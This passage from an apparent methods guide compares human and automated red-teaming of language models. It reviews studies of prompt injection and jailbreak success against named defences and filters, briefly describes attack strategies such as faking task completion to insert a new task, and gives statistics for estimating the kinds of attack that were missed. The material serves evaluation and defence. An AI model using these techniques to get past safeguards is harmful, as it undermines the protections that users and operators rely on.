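| The attacking model refuses | A refusal from the attacker and no attack on the target | Count it separately and try another model |
| A service fails | A timeout or error message, with no reply | Repeat the run |
| The scaffold is poor | Failed tool calls, unreadable attacks, or the same attack repeated because the attacker never received the target's reply | Repair the scaffold on practice targets, then rerun the test |
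| The case is impossible | No success by anyone, and the secret or tool is missing from the target's input | Exclude the case for both sides |
| The judge misses a success | The harmful action, followed by a verdict of failure | Correct the verdict and check similar cases |
| A person gives up or misreads the task | Very few attempts, or attempts at the wrong goal | Report the effort and improve the instructions |

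When an attacking model refuses some test cases, its success rate should be reported both over all cases and over the cases it attempted. If it refuses 40 of 100 cases and succeeds in 30 of the other 60, these rates are 30% and 50%. The first describes how useful the model is as a tester. The second is more informative about the target, though it may be misleading if the model refused the hardest or most dangerous cases.

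*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of 400 runs, reports refusals and service failures separately from other results. Gemini Flash-Lite had neither problem and fully broke the target in 85% of its runs, but it never reused a stolen password to get into another service. The logs would show no fault in that case, so an evaluator could notice the gap only by checking which strategies the attacker hadn't tried.

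### A protocol for the comparison

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems with a few decisions made in advance.

1. Before anyone attacks, fix the unit, the budget, what each side may see and change, and the labels for different strategies. Otherwise the evaluator could choose the measure that favours one side, or divide one side's attacks into more kinds after seeing them. Log costs, queries and time for both sides, even if only one of them is the official budget.

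2. Let both sides practise on one set of targets, then test them on targets that neither has seen. Freeze the scaffold and the human team's instructions before the final test. If the human result pools several people, run the model several times from a fresh start and pool those runs too.

3. Remove the attackers' names, timestamps and attempt counts from the records, mix the two sides' attacks, and give them to the same judges. Check samples of successes and failures from each side. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, participants could appeal against a verdict of failure, and human judges then reviewed it. A program won't appeal, so somebody has to review its failures as well.

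4. Report an interval with every rate. Two successes in 20 attempts give a 95% interval of about 1% to 32%, while ten in 1,000 give about 0.5% to 1.8%. These intervals assume independent attempts. If a few people or runs produced most of the attempts, calculate the interval by resampling whole people or runs, which will usually make it wider. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target. That is enough to detect a difference as large as 50% against 86% about four times in five, but smaller differences need many more runs.

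## What direct comparisons have found

Four studies published between April 2025 and July 2026 compare people directly with automated attackers, and none of them meets all the conditions of that protocol. Automated attackers did better in the first and fourth studies, and people did better in the second. In the third, teams with AI agents solved more on average, but a human team got the highest score.

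### Typing an attack or writing a program

Crucible, a free website run by Dreadnode, the security company behind the Llama Scout test, lets anyone practise attacking language models. In a typical challenge, a chatbot is instructed to protect a secret string, called a flag, and the attacker wins by extracting it. Users can type into a chat window or send their attempts from a program. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025.

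For their main result, Mulla and colleagues paired each user with each challenge they attacked and counted a pair as a success if the user ever solved the challenge. About 2% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they used any automation and 47.6% of those they attacked only by hand. They used automation in 347 pairs, about 5% of the total. In 187 of these they also worked by hand, and they succeeded in 63.1% of these mixed pairs, compared with 76.9% of the purely automated ones.

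"Automated" here means any program that sends attempts. Some programs worked through variations of one attack, and others changed their attacks in response to the replies. In one session against a chatbot connected to a database, a program sent 614 variations of a disguised request, and only the last one worked. A person presumably had the idea and the program did the repeating. The study therefore compares people who wrote programs with people who typed their attacks by hand, so it is weak evidence about attacks that a language model generates.

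The programs also made many more attempts per session. Mulla and colleagues report averages of 472.5 for automated sessions and 8.0 for manual ones. The first figure doesn't fit their other totals, because 868 automated sessions of that size would contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the whole dataset. Subtracting the manual attempts from the total leaves about 72 attempts per automated session. If every attempt, automated or manual, had a 2% chance of success, 8 attempts would produce at least one success 15% of the time and 72 attempts would do so 77% of the time. The number of attempts could therefore account for the whole gap.

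Another problem is that users chose whether to automate, and those who did were probably more skilled or more determined than the average visitor. The choice of challenges seems to explain almost none of the difference in success rates. If the manual users had attempted the same mix of challenges as the users who automated, and had succeeded at the manual rates that Mulla and colleagues report for each challenge, their overall success rate would have been about 48%, almost exactly what it was.

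The labels separating automated from manual sessions are also uncertain. A rule classified sessions with more than 1,000 attempts as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so a program that solved a challenge in five attempts would have been labelled manual. For less obvious sessions, the researchers used a trained classifier and then two language models as judges. One judge identified 580 automated sessions and the other 881. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated.

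When people succeeded, their median time to a solution was 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated approaches. In one case, a user extracted a flag on the twelfth attempt by presenting the request as part of a guessing game. People were faster by a median of 13 minutes on challenges that called for systematic exploration, while automated approaches were faster by 12 minutes on challenges where the model was connected to outside systems.

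These times should be treated with some caution. Mulla and colleagues say people were 5.2 times faster, but the two medians differ by a factor of nearly eight. They also report how long people took to solve the database challenge by hand, although their table shows that nobody solved it that way. Part of the human lead comes from selection, as they point out, because a user who solves a challenge by hand in two minutes has no reason to write a program for it.

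Automation had a higher success rate than manual attempts on 25 of the 30 challenges, though for several of these only one or two users had automated. The difference was clearest on two challenges, one of them the database chatbot, where every solution involved automation. About 20 people tried these two only by hand, without success.

### One search against hundreds of people

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published a comparison in which a language model wrote the attacks. Against most of the prompt injection defences, they used a search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro read earlier attempts with their scores and proposed new versions. Against most of the other defences, they trained an attacker by reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of test cases in which each automated attack succeeded. Ranges cover four target models.

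| Defence | How it works | Automated attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to focus on it | Search | 47–99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside material | Search | 69–100% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt tuned to prevent harmful answers | Trained attacker; gradient method | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | Trained attacker | 100% |
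| StruQ | Trains the model to resist injections | Trained attacker | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filters suspicious text | Search | 81–94% |
| PromptGuard | Filters suspicious text | Search | 75–99% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | Search | 49–71% |
| Model Armor | Filters suspicious text | Search | 56–90% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether an input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Trained attacker | Over 80% |
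| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | Search | 71–95% |

The figure for Data Sentinel measures how accurately the target carried out the attacker's task instead of its own. GPT-5 Mini had the lowest figure in every range and was also the hardest model to attack without an added defence, at 75%. The choice of model therefore mattered at least as much as most of the defences.

Over 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes in the accompanying contest. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON, and they also broke the filters. The study tested RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel only with automated attacks, so it can't compare human and automated attacks on those four.

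People and the search both attacked 29 combinations of a task, a model and a defence. For each combination, at least one person succeeded. The search succeeded on 20 (69%), using up to 800 queries for each. Nasr and colleagues conclude that evaluators can't yet rely on automated methods alone and that human experts remain a valuable complement.

The advice is reasonable, but the 100% counts a combination as broken if anyone in the crowd broke it. If 300 people each had only a 2% chance of breaking a given combination, at least one of them would succeed 99.8% of the time. The search had one run. The crowd won and almost certainly made more attempts than the search, just as the programs that beat people on Crucible made more attempts than the people did.

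Individual results were much closer. Of the three people who attempted all 29 combinations, only one beat the search, succeeding in 75% of them, about two more than the search did. Three people are too few to represent skilled attackers in general, and they may have tried harder on some combinations than others. But for an evaluator who can use only one person or one program, this comparison is more useful, and it shows little difference between them.

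The contest also gave participants a harder goal. To score, they had to make the agent carry out the harmful action and still complete the user's task, whereas for the search, the harmful action alone counted as success. Nasr and colleagues dropped the extra condition when they reported the human results, but the participants had designed their attacks to meet it.

The perfect human score is hard to reconcile with the contest's reported success rate of 0.0% of submissions for three pairs of a model and a defence, two of which involve GPT-5 behind the Protect AI filter. Successes may have been so rare that the rate rounded to zero, or those pairs may not have been among the 29.

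### AI-assisted teams in a hacking contest

NeuroGrid was a general hacking contest and bears on the question only indirectly. Only one of its nine categories was about AI, and the others included cryptography, web security and forensics. Hack The Box, which sells cybersecurity training, hosted the contest over 72 hours in November 2025 and published the results in *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a March 2026 briefing for security executives. Human-only teams and teams with AI agents attempted the same 36 challenges in separate versions of the event. The analysis covers the 958 human teams and 120 AI-assisted teams that attempted at least one challenge.

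For each challenge, Hack The Box divided the share of AI-assisted teams that solved it by the share of human teams that did, then averaged the ratios. The average was 3.2 for all teams, 2.84 for the top quarter of each group, 2.3 for the top tenth and 1.69 for the top 5%. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

An average of ratios can exaggerate a difference. If 80% of both groups solve one challenge, while 10% of the AI-assisted teams and 1% of the human teams solve another, the ratios are 1 and 10. These average 5.5, although the AI-assisted teams have solved only about 11% more overall. Among NeuroGrid teams that solved at least one challenge, those with AI agents solved an average of 27% of the challenges and those without solved 16%, a ratio of 1.7. More than half of the human teams solved nothing, compared with just over a quarter of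 the AI-assisted teams. Including the teams that solved nothing lowers the solve rates to about 20% and 7% and raises the ratio to about 2.7. The rest of the difference, from 2.7 to 3.2, comes from averaging the ratios.

Hack The Box interprets the fall in the ratio from 3.2 to 1.69 as evidence that AI adds less to experts' success rate. That may be true, but the ratio would probably have fallen anyway, because restricting the comparison to the top teams removes the many human teams that signed up, tried a challenge and gave up. It also limits the ratio. If half of the top human teams solve a challenge, the ratio for that challenge can't exceed 2. The sample is also small, since the top 5% of 120 teams is only six teams.

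The AI-assisted teams' advantage also varied with the task. It averaged 2.40 on easy challenges, 3.89 on medium ones and 2.97 on hard ones. By category, it ranged from 1.68 in forensics to 5.15 in secure coding. The best human team solved three challenges that no AI-assisted team solved. This is good evidence that the AI-assisted teams of November 2025 missed things that people could find, but weaker evidence about the typical expert, because the best of 958 human teams is likely to be more exceptional than the best of 120 AI-assisted teams.

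People also supervised the AI agents. 0ca (2025), who came fifth, reports in *Neurogrid CTF* solving no challenge by hand, but started the agents, watched for when they stopped, and encouraged them to try something new when they gave up. 0ca began with a free model on six machines, which solved eight challenges, and moved to stronger models and better scaffolds when progress slowed. Five solutions came from a more interactive phase that 0ca calls "human-in-the-loop". Because a person decided which agent to use on each challenge and when to persist, NeuroGrid compares people who had AI agents with people who didn't.

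Budget also limited the result. 0ca held back the most expensive models because they seemed unlikely to solve hard challenges, but on the last day used one to solve two hard challenges and two medium ones. An entrant with more money or more confidence in the models might have scored higher with the same technology.

Reports disagree about how AI assistance affected speed. Hack The Box reports that AI-assisted teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved challenges and about four times as fast among the top 5%. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes the AI-assisted teams as marginally slower on average. IT Brief New Zealand reports that lower-ranked AI-assisted teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops. All three accounts are consistent with the strongest teams gaining the most speed,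 but the average effect is unclear. Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that companies should train their staff to work with AI agents.

### A trained attacker on the Arena's scenarios

OpenAI reported the most lopsided result. In its announcement, Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red, the company's trained attacker, succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. Press reports in July 2026 gave the same figures. The scenarios came from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, and the target was GPT-5.1. Using an internal copy of the Arena, the researchers removed the human-written attacks and had each attacking model write new ones for the same places.

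GPT-5.5 roughly matched people when it had no access to the target and did better when it could query it. GPT-Red, which could also query the target, did best. In a separate analysis, Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red tended to query the target more often than GPT-5.5 did. GPT-Red also succeeded more often when both made the same number of queries, so the extra queries don't explain its whole lead.

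The 84% and the 13% may not measure the same thing. The announcement gives both as shares of scenarios, while the paper describes them as average attack success rates. If the 13% were the share of scenarios in which at least one participant succeeded, it would be surprisingly low, because Dziemian and colleagues found that participants broke even the most resistant model in the contest, Claude Opus 4.5, in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). The 13% is much closer to the share of submitted attacks that succeeded across the Arena, so it is probably an average over human attacks, including those by beginners.

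If so, the comparison is between one trained attacker, which could test its drafts and submit the best, and the average human submission. It doesn't show how GPT-Red compares with the best participants, or with all of them together. On OpenAI's evidence, GPT-Red is much more reliable than a typical contestant, but it could still be less reliable than a good specialist.

Each side also had some advantages in access. Both could test attacks before submitting them. People also saw the whole conversation in which the attack would appear, but they didn't know which model they were attacking because the organisers had replaced the models' names with random labels. GPT-Red had trained against a range of OpenAI's models, which may share weaknesses with GPT-5.1.

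Effort also differed. Arena participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and most models attracted between 130 and 160 people. Nobody had to attack GPT-5.1 in every scenario, so some scenarios may have received only a few casual attempts. GPT-Red had a fixed list of scenarios to attack, and boredom didn't reduce its effort. A fairer test would pay experienced participants to work through the same list, with the same number of queries for each scenario.

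Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red missed. This matters here because attackers in the Arena controlled only their strategy and wording. In the office assistant's case, such a comparison would measure who writes the better malicious email, but not who realises that a shared calendar is an easier way in.

### Why the winner changed

Attacks designed by people appear to have gone from clearly outperforming those generated by language models in October 2025 to doing far worse in July 2026. The table shows the four comparisons.

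| Comparison | Automated side | Human side | What counts as a success | Automated result | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mulla and colleagues | Users who wrote programs, some of whom also typed | Users who only typed | The user ever solves the challenge | 69.5% | 47.6% |
| Nasr and colleagues, whole contest | One run of a search | Every participant, pooled | Any success on the combination | 69% | 100% |
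| Nasr and colleagues, individuals | One run of a search | The best of three people | Any success on the combination | 69% | 75% |
| Hack The Box, best teams | AI agents with human supervisors | A human-only team | The team solves the challenge | 32 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Wallace and colleagues | One trained attacker | Arena participants, probably averaged | A successful attack on the scenario | 84% | 13% |

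Much of the reversal comes from how the researchers counted human successes. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, between 0% and 44% of human submissions succeeded, depending on the model and the defence. The automated search, which scored 69%, would have beaten people in 2025 by that measure. If OpenAI had counted a scenario as a human success whenever any Arena participant broke it, people would almost certainly have scored well above 13%.

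The automated results of 69% and 84% aren't directly comparable either. The search attacked several models, most of them behind an added defence, on AgentDojo tasks, while GPT-Red attacked one model on the Arena's scenarios. The 15-point difference could be due to a better attacker, easier targets or both.

There is some evidence that the models have become better attackers. In 2025, the search typically needed between 13 and 110 queries to find its first successful attack, depending on the model and the defence. In 2026, GPT-5.5 matched the average human result with a single attack and no queries, although the people could test their attacks first. The targets differed, so this comparison doesn't measure how much the models improved, but GPT-5.5's result without feedback shows that it is a capable attacker.

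GPT-Red's lead over GPT-5.5 is stronger evidence because both attacked the same target in the same scenarios with the same tools. Training made the attacker better, and this conclusion doesn't depend on who entered the Arena or the method of averaging their attacks. But the evidence comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models.

Models were also quickly getting better at hacking in general. 0ca notes that the share of Cybench hacking challenges that leading models solved rose from 20% to 86% in the ten months before NeuroGrid. The models of late 2026 might solve the three challenges that no AI-assisted team solved in November 2025, so that contest isn't a good guide to what current agents can't do.

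The target models have also changed. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 partly on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red's success rate against it in the Arena's scenarios fell below 4%. The old human attacks from the Arena also failed against GPT-5.6, but people wrote them for earlier models, and Nasr and colleagues had already shown that the failure of old attacks proves little. It would be more informative to have skilled people attack GPT-5.6 itself and adapt when their attacks fail, because OpenAI tested the model with the same attacker it had been trained to resist.

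## Counting kinds of attack and estimating what was missed

OpenAI's 84% success rate for GPT-Red doesn't measure how many different strategies it used. A count of successes is also a poor guide to how many kinds of attack were found, since 63 of the successful attacks in the Arena came from a single template.

Repeats also make results look more certain than they are. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing models for dangerous capabilities, checked its own set of 200 questions for near-copies. For each pair, it divided the number of eight-character sequences the two questions shared by the number that appeared in either. At a cut-off of 80%, 38 questions were redundant, which left 162. A confidence interval that treats all 200 as independent is therefore too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or about 1.11. If a hundred attacks amounted to only one independent attack, the factor would be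 10.

Comparing characters finds copies but misses paraphrases. To count kinds of attack, an evaluator needs a measure that responds to how an attack works.

### Distance between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives a distance, and the average distance over all pairs of attacks is a score for variety. Computing this score takes little computing power and doesn't require a list of strategies.

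Embeddings mostly reflect what a text is about. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write attacks that combined 50 harmful goals with strategies from two published lists. For one list and one embedding model, attacks that shared both a goal and a strategy had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing only the strategy lowered this to 0.65, while changing only the goal lowered it to 0.35. Across both lists and two embedding models, a new strategy lowered similarity by 0.07 to 0.13 and a new goal by 0.28 to 0.37. A red team that applies one strategy to many goals can therefore look more varied than a team that tries many strategies on one goal.

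Song and colleagues correct for this by removing the part of each embedding that a linear formula could use to predict the goal. On AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, the correction cut the variety score of one automated attacker, ADV-LLM, from 0.305 to 0.004, which means that nearly all its apparent variety came from the requests it had received.

The correction can also change which attacker looks more varied, even when only attacks with the same goal are compared. On that measure, the attacker X-Teaming scored higher than TROJail before the correction (0.267 against 0.243) and much lower after it (0.212 against 0.350).

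The corrected result still mixes strategy with tone, format and wording. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that one trained attacker earned rewards for variety by changing letter case and adding irrelevant text. A crowd of several hundred people would have a similar advantage without trying, because each person writes in a different style.

Attack Diversity Retention, which Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, uses to track an attacker during training, compares only attacks with the same goal. Let *d*(before) be the average distance between the untrained attacker's attacks for one request, and *d*(after) the same average for the trained attacker. Then

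Attack Diversity Retention = sum of *d*(after) over all requests / sum of *d*(before) over the same requests.

If the distances for two requests fall from 0.20 and 0.30 to 0.10 and 0.25, the ratio is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70, so the attacker has kept 70% of its original spread. Tava counts a ratio reliably below 0.75 as a loss of diversity, provided the attacks still work. All three attackers in the experiment ended below 0.75.

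The ratio can fall for reasons unrelated to strategy. Before training, the average distance between two long attacks was about 0.20, compared with about 0.25 between two short ones. An attacker that learns to write longer messages may therefore seem to have narrowed its range. The ratio is also relative to the attacker's own starting point, so an attacker that began with two strategies and kept both could score 1. People have no untrained version to serve as a baseline, so the ratio is unsuitable for comparing them with a model.

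### Labels from a fixed list

A more direct method is to list strategies, label each successful attack and count the labels. For example, Wei and colleagues define coverage as the number of threat categories, out of six, in which their program found something. Tava labels each successful attack with the nearest of seven short descriptions in embedding space, or "Other" if none is close.

Labels also make it possible to measure how evenly an attacker uses its strategies. If a share *p* of attacks uses each strategy, the evenness of *S* strategies is

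*J* = −(sum of *p* ln *p*) / ln *S*.

Two strategies used equally often give an evenness of 1, while a split of 90% to 10% gives 0.47. Evenness doesn't measure coverage, so an attacker that divides its attempts equally between two strategies scores 1 even if it missed eighteen others that would have worked.

A study can't count more kinds of attack than its list has labels. Song and colleagues used seven labels to train their attacker and a dictionary of 397 to evaluate it. Seven attacks, one for each training label, would cover 100% of the training list but might cover only 2% of the dictionary. Giving each attack a single label, as Tava's scheme does, also hides combinations of strategies, and attempts in the Arena used four strategies on average.

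A longer list isn't necessarily better. One of the 397 entries describes asking where to obtain illegal goods, which is closer to a goal than to a strategy. Another describes asking for help with wrongdoing without any disguise. The labelling adds further errors. Song and colleagues' program uses embeddings to find the 20 entries nearest to each message, and a small language model then picks those that apply, quoting at least 15 characters of the message as evidence for each. A label can still be wrong when the quotation is accurate. The evaluator should have two people label a sample independently and measure their agreement, for instance with the kappa statistic that Ganguli and colleagues used.

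More successes usually produce more strategy labels, so a fair comparison needs equal numbers of successes. Ecologists comparing insect catches of different sizes use rarefaction, which estimates how many species a smaller catch would have contained. Song and colleagues shuffled each attacker's successes 80 times and averaged the number of different strategies among the first *x*. At equal numbers of successes, their attacker found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many strategies as SEMA, the strongest rival, depending on the target. This is better evidence of variety than its embedding score, because they trained the attacker to increase embedding distance but didn't use the 397 labels in training.

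### A learned dictionary of strategies

He and colleagues avoid writing a list in advance by learning one from the attacks. A language model reads each successful prompt injection and writes one or more explanations of how it redirects the agent, leaving out details such as email addresses and account numbers. A program then converts the explanations into embeddings and searches for a smaller set of vectors, called primitives, that can be combined to reproduce them. Each explanation *x* should be approximately

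*x* ≈ *γ*₁*d*₁ + *γ*₂*d*₂ + … + *γ*ₖ*d*ₖ,

where the *d*s are the primitives and most of the weights *γ* are zero. A language model names and describes each primitive, and the program merges any that are nearly the same. One primitive, for example, consists of pretending that the user's task is finished and then supplying a new one.

To test whether the dictionary covers a new attack, the program finds the primitives that best reproduce the attack's explanations. A language model then rates, from 1 to 5, how completely those primitives explain how the attack works. He and colleagues rescale each rating from 0 to 1 and average the results to get the Explainability Score. An attack with two explanations, rated 5 and 2, would score (1 + 0.25)/2, or about 0.63.

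An evaluator can build one dictionary from the human team's successful attacks and another from the model's, then score both on attacks from neither source. Unlike a fixed list, this method can identify strategies that nobody named beforehand and treat one attack as a combination of several.

The result depends heavily on which outside attacks the evaluator chooses. He and colleagues measured coverage on a single family, ChatInject, which imitates the formatting that separates the parts of a conversation. A team with twenty strategies but none like ChatInject could score lower than a team that had found little besides similar attacks. Vague primitives could also inflate the rating, since one such as "makes the new task look legitimate" could explain a large share of all prompt injections. He and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't checked the ratings against human judgement.

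The score can fall as the collection of attacks grows. This happened with one of the attackers tested, perhaps because repeated strategies dominated the dictionary. Adding attacks can't reduce real coverage of a fixed target, so such a drop is a fault in the measure. Removing near-copies before building the dictionary should help, as should using several families of outside attacks, including some designed by people.

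### Transfer between targets

The transfer rate is the share of attacks developed on one target that also work, unchanged, on another. A high rate suggests that the attacks exploit a weakness the targets share, but it can occur even if every attack uses the same strategy.

Song and colleagues' results for AdvBench show that transfer has little to do with variety. In each case, the attacker wrote ten attacks per request without access to Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last two columns give the share of requests for which at least one attack worked.

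| Attacker | Variety before removing the goal | Variety after removing the goal | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 0.305 | 0.004 | 2% | 9% |
| SEMA | 0.338 | 0.174 | 24% | 94% |
| TROJail | 0.393 | 0.340 | 11% | 21% |
| CoFiBreak | 0.372 | 0.363 | 71% | 93% |

TROJail's attacks were about twice as varied as SEMA's after the correction, but SEMA's worked on more than four times as many requests against Gemini. Part of the gap in success may be because Song and colleagues built their version of TROJail on a smaller model. Success also depended heavily on the target. SEMA and CoFiBreak were about equally successful against Gemini, but CoFiBreak was nearly three times as successful as SEMA against Claude.

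A failure to transfer is also hard to interpret. The strategy may not work on the second target, or it may only need new wording, and a test that reuses the attack unchanged can't distinguish between the two. Transfer is more useful for deciding whether two attacks differ in kind. If one attack repeatedly works on targets A and B and the other only on target C, they probably exploit different weaknesses, even if a labeller gave them the same name.

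### Estimating the kinds nobody found

All four measures describe attacks that somebody has already produced. To calculate coverage, the evaluator must also estimate how many kinds are missing.

Ecologists who catch insects in a forest can use statistics to estimate how many species their nets missed. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applies the same statistics to fuzzers, which are programs that test software by generating huge numbers of inputs. In red teaming, each successful attack corresponds to a captured insect and each strategy to a species.

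The rare kinds carry most of the information. If a team has seen every strategy dozens of times, it has probably found everything its methods can readily produce. If half the strategies have turned up only once, there are probably others that it narrowly missed. The Chao1 estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, turns this into a formula:

estimated total = observed kinds + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂),

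where *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and *f*₂ the number seen exactly twice.

The formula follows from a short argument. Suppose a kind turns up *λ* times on average in a test of a given length, with the actual number varying by chance according to a Poisson distribution. The chances of seeing it zero times, once and twice are e^(−*λ*), *λ*e^(−*λ*) and ½*λ*²e^(−*λ*). Adding these over all kinds gives the expected values of *f*₀, *f*₁ and *f*₂, where *f*₀ is the number of kinds nobody saw. A standard inequality, Cauchy–Schwarz, says that for these expected values

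*f*₁² ≤ *f*₀ × 2*f*₂, and therefore *f*₀ ≥ *f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

The two sides are equal only if every kind of attack is equally likely to turn up. Some kinds are usually much rarer than others, so Chao1 is better understood as a minimum than a best guess.

Böhme's example of a fuzzer testing an image-processing library illustrates how accurate the estimate can be. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths through the program, 447 of them only once and 70 exactly twice. The formula gives a total of about 6,370, so the fuzzer had covered an estimated 78%. After 24 hours, it had found about 150 more paths and the estimated total had dropped to about 5,200, which put coverage at 98%. Böhme considers that a reasonable point to stop. By the end of the week, however, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, more than the total estimated after one day. An error of about 4% is respectable, but the fuzzer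 ran 125 million inputs on the first day, while a red team has dozens of successes to work from.

#### Two invented teams

Suppose a human team tests the office assistant and finds 20 kinds of attack, ten of them once and four twice. An automated attacker finds 12 kinds, one of them once and three twice. The estimates are

people: 20 + 10² / (2 × 4) = 32.5

model: 12 + 1² / (2 × 3) ≈ 12.2.

The people seem to have found about 62% of the kinds of attack estimated to be within their reach, and the model nearly 99% of those within its own. The two totals differ in what they cover because, according to Böhme, such estimates apply only to inputs that a particular fuzzer can generate. The model's total of 12.2 means that it has found almost all the kinds of attack it is likely to produce. That total doesn't cover strategies the model would never try, and the people have already found at least eight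 more kinds than it did.

The human estimate is also very sensitive to labelling, and a single decision about what counts as a kind can move it by more than ten. If a reviewer decides that two of the kinds seen once are the same, the team has 19 kinds, eight seen once and five twice, and the estimate falls to 25.4. If the reviewer instead splits a kind seen twice into two kinds, the estimate rises to 45.

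Researchers usually put an interval around an estimate by resampling the data many times, but resampling can't introduce a strategy that nobody found. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a study of rare failures in code written by language models, gives the same warning about its own intervals.

#### When the counts mislead

The formula also assumes that each kind's chance of turning up stays about the same throughout the test, which is a poor assumption for an attacker that learns. Böhme's fuzzer adapted too, because it built new inputs from earlier ones that had reached new parts of the program. Ten minutes into the test, it had run 70.5% of the program's statements, and a related formula predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes. The actual figure was 83.3%. An attacker that discovers a new family of strategies could cause a similar jump after the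 estimate has levelled off.

Copying successful attacks also distorts the counts. If a program automatically writes fifty variants of each attack that works, no kind appears only once and the estimated number of missing kinds is zero. If people deliberately avoid repeating themselves, nearly every kind appears only once and the estimate becomes very large. A sensible remedy is to count the independent sessions in which each kind appeared, ignoring repeats within a session. This also allows one attack to contain several strategies.

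### Comparing two teams

The overlap between two teams' attacks provides another estimate. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch a second group. If a third of the second group have marks, the first catch probably contained about a third of the fish in the lake.

Suppose that eight of the automated attacker's 12 kinds are also among the human team's 20. The people found two-thirds of the model's kinds, so if those are a fair sample, they found two-thirds of all kinds. The estimated total is

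20 × 12 / 8 = 30.

Together the teams found 20 + 12 − 8 = 24 kinds, which leaves about six that both missed. As with Chao1, small changes in the counts can change the estimate a lot. With six shared kinds instead of eight, the estimated total would be 40, and with ten it would be 24.

The evaluator has to match the two teams' attacks kind by kind, using the same labels for both. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an AI system that had to use capture–recapture to estimate how many unique documents several collections contained. The system named the method in its work but instead scaled up a small sample, and it did not identify copies with the digital fingerprints it had already downloaded. An evaluator who guesses the overlap from a few similar-looking attacks would make much the same mistake.

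The calculation assumes that the model's finding a strategy makes it neither more nor less likely that people found it too. Training a model on human attacks breaks this assumption. Suppose 40 kinds actually work and the people have found 20 of them. A model that found 12 kinds independently should share about half of them, or six, and the estimate would be correct:

20 × 12 / 6 = 40.

If the model learned from human attacks, it will find familiar kinds more often. If the teams share eight kinds instead of six, the estimate falls to 30. They would then have found 24 of the 40 kinds and missed 16, but the evaluator would believe they had missed only six.

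This lack of independence is hard to avoid. Gray Swan's Shade and the AHA system both drew on attacks from the Arena, and most language models were probably trained on text about published jailbreaks. Human teams read the same publications, so two teams may not be independent of each other either.

Two teams that have never influenced each other will still tend to find the same easy attacks. Suppose there are ten easy kinds that both teams always find and 50 hard ones. The people and the model search independently, and the people find ten of the hard kinds while the model finds two. They would share about 10.4 kinds on average, so the estimated total would be 20 × 12 / 10.4, or about 23, when the true number is 60.

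Teams that deliberately divide the work cause the opposite error. If the evaluator tells the model to avoid everything the people have tried, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which describes a system for finding and grouping language models' mistakes, treats low overlap with existing benchmarks as a sign of novelty. That is reasonable when the aim is to find something new, but that overlap can't then be used to estimate the total.

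An evaluator can check for dependence by recruiting a second human team whose attacks the model has never seen. If the model shares many more kinds of attack with the first team than with the second, and the two teams are otherwise similar, the estimate based on the first team is probably too low.

### When to stop

A firm doesn't need to know the total number of strategies to decide whether to continue. It can instead estimate the chance that the next successful attack will be of a new kind. The Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking Enigma codes, gives this chance as

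*f*₁ / *n*,

where *n* is the number of successful attacks so far. To understand why, imagine removing each attack from the record in turn and asking whether its kind would have been new to the rest. The answer is yes only for the *f*₁ attacks whose kinds appear once.

Suppose the human team needed 60 successful attacks to find its 20 kinds, while the automated attacker needed 600 to find its 12. The chance that the next success is a new kind of attack is 10/60 for the human team and 1/600 for the automated attacker. The human team should therefore need about six more successes to find a new kind, and the automated attacker about 600.

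The prices from the earlier cost example turn this into a stopping rule. If a success costs *c* and a new kind of attack is worth *v* to the firm, the next new kind will cost about *c* × *n* / *f*₁. The firm should stop when this exceeds *v*, or equivalently when

*f*₁ / *n* < *c* / *v*.

A success costs $100 when a person finds it and $7 when the model does. At about 6 successes per new kind of attack for the people and 600 for the model, the next new kind should cost about $600 from the people and $4,200 from the model. If the firm values a new kind at $1,000, it should keep paying the people and stop running the model, even though each of the model's successes is much cheaper.

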